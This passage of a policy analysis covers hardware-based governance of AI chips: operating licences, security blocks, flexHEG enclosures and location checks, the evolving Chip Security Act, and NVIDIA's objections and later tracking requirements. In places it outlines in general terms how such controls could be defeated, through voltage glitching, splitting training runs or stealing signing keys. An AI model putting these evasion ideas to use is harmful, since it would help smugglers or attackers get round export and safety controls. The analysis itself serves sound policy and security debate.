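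Even complete records can mislead a regulator if a developer splits a large training run into smaller jobs. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each, according to one RAND analysis. The regulator would have to know which jobs belonged together. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on owners who disguise their work.

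*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, as a basis for agreements between rival governments. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions would pass. This processor could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. It could also enforce the limit by blocking further training. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

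The design would be open source, so a government would not have to rely on NVIDIA's account of how it worked. Changes to the rules could require signatures from several states. But the guarantee processor can check only the computation, not its purpose. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also get round a size limit by combining several smaller models into a large system, though that system would probably be less capable.

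The 2024 proposal mentions a prototype, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, that was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A technical report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), said the system should be ready to deploy by 2027 to be most useful. That date now looks very optimistic, partly because nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

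### One check or thousands

A firmware licence has a single point of failure, because an attacker who can make the firmware accept an invalid licence, or skip the check, can use the whole chip. One known technique is to disturb the chip's voltage during the check to cause an error. RAND warned that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Software flaws could be worse, since an attacker who finds one can use it on thousands of chips. Any chip not yet updated to the corrected firmware could stay unlocked indefinitely.

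*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple but necessary function, such as addition or data routing, and would disable it when the block's own allowance ran out. To renew the allowance, the block would generate a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number. To bypass the check, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

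This design also avoids a problem with location checks, which fail if someone extracts the chip's private key. A security block needs only the licence issuer's public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls that figure too low, because protection against voltage attacks and leaked signals also takes up space. Even at five times the size, though, the blocks would occupy only about 2.5% of the chip. A shared flaw is a more serious concern, since 10,000 copies of the same circuit could all fail in the same way. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. All of these designs would require a new generation of chips.

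### How close the designs are

In August 2024, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on how feasible these mechanisms were. It led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, co-written by Kulp, which calls research on licensing AI chips "nascent". The paper leaves open whether existing secure boot could protect a licence and how to verify licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. It favours methods that can work on existing hardware, because a redesign could take years while uncontrolled chips accumulate.

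Sealed enclosures would be especially awkward to operate. They can interfere with cooling and keep engineers from repairing faulty hardware, and their sensors can give false alarms. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have nearly three a day. This would be disruptive if every alarm erased a chip's keys, and much worse if it destroyed the chip.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Those most relevant to licences and metering came out as follows:

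| Rating | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Reporting large training runs; recognising AI training in cooperative data centres |
| Near-term | Attestation with existing commercial technology; limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; licences enforced by hardware; off-switches; flexHEGs |
| Speculative | Networking limits built into the chip; joint approval of training runs by several parties |

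These ratings seem to conflict with Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, but much of the difference comes from the standard of security being applied. Petrie accepted that a firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attack, and hoped only to make such attacks expensive and unreliable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes periodic authorisation for AI chips, with the similar aim of reducing the number of working smuggled chips rather than achieving perfect security. By that standard, a firmware licence could be worthwhile if smugglers had to attack chips one at a time, but not if they could download a program that unlocked them all.

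### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can decide which data centres keep running. Petrie would not give this power to chip makers, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. The signing key would also be an obvious target. A thief could use it to license any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy could eventually disable all the chips.

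Splitting the key among several governments would reduce both the risk of theft and the power of any one government. For an ally that depends on American chips, the effect would depend on how many signatures a licence needs. If every government must sign, any one of them could stop the chips in the ally's data centres by refusing. If one signature is enough, Washington could not cut the ally off alone, but a single lenient government could keep diverted chips running.

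Renewal could also fail by accident. Suppose a storm cuts off power and internet access at a hospital that runs its own GPUs. Under Petrie's firmware design, the hospital could restart them with spare licences it had stored. Stored licences would not work with the main version of his security blocks, because each block starts again from zero and needs a licence for a new random number. As emergency measures, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the licences on a storage device. RAND's fallback to 1% performance would help little, since an hour's work would take more than four days.

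Petrie and colleagues propose a better safeguard, a "baseline ruleset" that would apply whenever a licence lapsed. It might permanently allow small clusters, or models that the authorities had approved as safe. The hospital could then keep using an approved model to read scans. But a smuggler could use the same exemption, and the authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in it, because owners could refuse the update.

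Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has said he plans a bill to require licences to operate advanced GPUs. His bill would go well beyond the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require exported chips to carry a mechanism to detect diversion. NVIDIA's complaint about kill switches would also apply more strongly to Foster's bill. Petrie and colleagues themselves describe a licence required for general use as "effectively a remote off-switch".

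## NVIDIA's objections and how its position has changed

NVIDIA published its case against kill switches in August 2025, three months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. Both the bill and the company's position have since changed considerably.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the House version with Foster, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the annual defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country Commerce names.

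The definition of a mechanism is broad. It includes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

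Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Japan might only have to certify its inventory, while a new cloud firm in Malaysia might need its chips to respond to a landmark server. The Act could therefore take effect without any chip having to prove its location. It would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which location checks need to work well.

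Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. Commerce would then review possible improvements and could require stronger mechanisms later. It could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. For a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

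The amendment also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing prevents a device from working outside a chosen area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, has answered NVIDIA by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The June wording is weaker. It does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, whereas an outright ban would have said that the department "may not" require one. A nearby clause also preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce would still struggle to justify a kill switch under a law about detecting diversion.

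### How the bill changed

The bill that senators introduced in May 2025 was stricter, giving Commerce 180 days and calling specifically for location verification. It also required the department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which gave some basis for the fear of kill switches. The June 2026 text drops that requirement, though Commerce could still study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

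The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 already had the one-year deadline and allowed audits as an alternative. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations, so a reluctant department could recommend very little.

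Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic" in the audit option. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The replica servers alleged in the Supermicro case suggest this is a practical concern. Random or short-notice visits would be harder to prepare for, and Commerce could still require them in its regulations.

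### Progress through Congress

*Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) carried a report in July 2026 that the Senate's main package of changes to the defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Attaching these measures to the defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, could help them become law because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

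Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. This was the first time he had signalled support, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released or voted on the final text, so the terms could still differ from Huizenga's June version.

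### NVIDIA's case against built-in controls

The company's fullest objection is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A control that the owner cannot refuse or remove is a permanent weakness in the chip.
2. Attackers will find such weaknesses and use them, as the Clipper chip showed in the 1990s.
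3. The mere suspicion of a hidden control makes customers distrust American technology.
4. Optional software does not have these problems, because the owner knows about it and controls it.
5. Governments should therefore not require kill switches or other built-in controls.

Reber mainly objects to controls that can disable a GPU remotely. He compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. The comparison is reasonable for an operating licence, but not for a location check, which does not disable the GPU.

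### A weakness the owner cannot remove

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already sign the replies that a timing check needs. NVIDIA could add the rest through software or firmware and correct any flaws with an update. The June text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location verification. An owner could refuse to answer a landmark server. Refusing might lead to an inspection or prevent the owner from buying more chips, but the chip would keep running.

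An operating licence would leave the owner no such choice. NVIDIA could still correct a licence built in firmware. Petrie's hardware version would build the licence's circuits into the silicon, so a design flaw in them could last as long as the chip. Reber's premise is strongest against this version, which is also meant to be the hardest for smugglers to defeat.

### What an attacker could do

An attacker who compromised a location service could make honest customers appear to have moved their chips, which could send inspectors to innocent companies. The attacker could also steal a list of where those customers keep their chips, which could help a thief or saboteur. Neither attack would shut down a data centre, but an attacker who blocked licence renewals could shut down many at once, so Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies much more directly to licences.

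Reber illustrates the danger with GPUs in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles. The June text excludes any chip inside the United States and any product not designed or marketed for data centres, so it would leave out most of his examples. A hospital abroad that rents data-centre GPUs to analyse its scans would still depend on chips the Act covers. A failed licence renewal could interrupt the hospital's work, though a location check would not.

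Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, mainly for telephones. The government would keep copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt calls. He says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

Clipper's best-known flaw does not fit his argument perfectly. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep Clipper's encryption while evading the government's access, but his method did not let anyone listen to other people's calls. The nearest equivalent today would be a smuggler who gets round an operating licence. That is a good reason to doubt that a licence would be effective, but it does not show that honest owners would be less safe.

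The stored keys endangered honest users because a thief could have used them to decrypt private calls. The key that signs operating licences would be a similarly valuable target. Landmark servers need only the chips' public keys, which would not let a thief read a customer's data or disable a GPU.

### Suspicion and the H20

On 31 July 2025, days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that the H20 had a backdoor. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the chip.

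This is fairly good evidence that suspicion can reduce sales, because the Chip Security Act was only a proposal and the regulator had published no proof of a backdoor. However, Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and the allegation gave it a convenient reason to push them to do so. NVIDIA's opposition to built-in controls did not protect it from suspicion. Publishing the location protocol and letting outsiders test it would probably reassure a doubtful customer more than another denial.

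China is also a poor guide to how other buyers would react. By December 2026, NVIDIA had stopped selling the H200 in China and had told investors not to expect revenue there, although Faisal reports that sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. The Act would matter more to customers in places such as Malaysia, the Gulf states and Europe. Fleet Intelligence already had users when NVIDIA announced its wider requirement, so at least some customers will tolerate monitoring. It would be harder to persuade customers to accept licences, because they would have to trust whoever signed the renewals.

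### Where optional software falls short

Some supporters of chip controls point out that phone owners accept features for finding or wiping a lost phone. Reber replies that users choose those features and can turn them off. That choice matters to honest customers, but smugglers can turn the software off too, so an optional tool will mostly monitor companies that have little to hide.

NVIDIA can make the software compulsory without building anything into the chip. It could, for example, refuse future sales or partner status to a cloud company that would not run the agent, though the company would still control its machines. Reber's post does not discuss this arrangement, but NVIDIA has since adopted something close to it.

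### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026 when it opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The association's objection to timing checks has merit, because they remain unproven at the scale the bill would need. But the March bill required Commerce to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect, and let the department choose audits instead. The objection is therefore a better argument against requiring timing checks everywhere than against the bill as a whole.

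NVIDIA may have been more confident in private. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America, Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this.

Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in portraying it as practical. Still, NVIDIA had already disclosed its optional location software in December 2025, which makes his account plausible. If NVIDIA did say the measures were possible, it would have little reason to rely on the industry association's doubts about feasibility, though it could still oppose a law requiring them.

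### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA seems to have made monitoring a condition for some partners before it announced a general policy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its national security and export compliance programmes. It said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence*).

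The company also created a chief compliance officer post, which will report to the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Martin adds that NVIDIA plans to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules to GPU servers worldwide. This could help with remote rentals, which a location check cannot detect.

Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the neocloud requirement. The timing of the announcement suggests that political pressure played a part, since it came the same week Jensen Huang, who had resigned and then returned as chief executive, was due to face questions in Congress.

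NVIDIA's requirement is also narrower than the Chip Security Act because it applies only to foreign neoclouds. The Act would apply to covered chips sent abroad regardless of who received them, including universities and ordinary companies. NVIDIA's requirement will do little about a front company that buys servers from a reseller and never presents itself as a cloud provider, unless NVIDIA or the reseller finds out who the buyer is.

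### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The senators were also examining whether Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, had diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Huang said he had not believed it was doing so.

Huang did accept that smuggling was taking place, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of having sworn earlier that there was no evidence of it. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang explained that NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, whose machines then go to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips can leak out along the way.

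This explanation supports the case for checking chips after delivery, because vetting NVIDIA's first customer is not enough if diversion often happens after the chips leave that customer. Huang nevertheless testified that he had "great confidence" that NVIDIA's customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Both statements could be true if later owners do the smuggling, but NVIDIA would need reliable information about those owners to know that.

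In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that NVIDIA developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. This is a change of emphasis, because the company had presented the product mainly as a way to find faulty or idle chips. Huang also writes that no company can stop smuggling alone, and promises to share information with the government.

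His written statement does not mention the Chip Security Act. Scott told him at the hearing that he hoped for "full throated" support for some of the coming export bills. Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained that NVIDIA had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it. Banks's bill concerned chip sales, so NVIDIA's claimed support for it does not show that the company supports compulsory location checks.

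NVIDIA has now accepted that its chips are being smuggled, that software can help detect this, and that it can require some customers to run that software. In his statement, Huang stopped short of accepting a legal duty to track every exported chip, or an independent operator for the checks. But he said that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply, so the company would presumably follow the Chip Security Act if it passed. A law mandating operating licences would require much more of NVIDIA, because the company would have to build the kind of control that Reber said its chips should not have.
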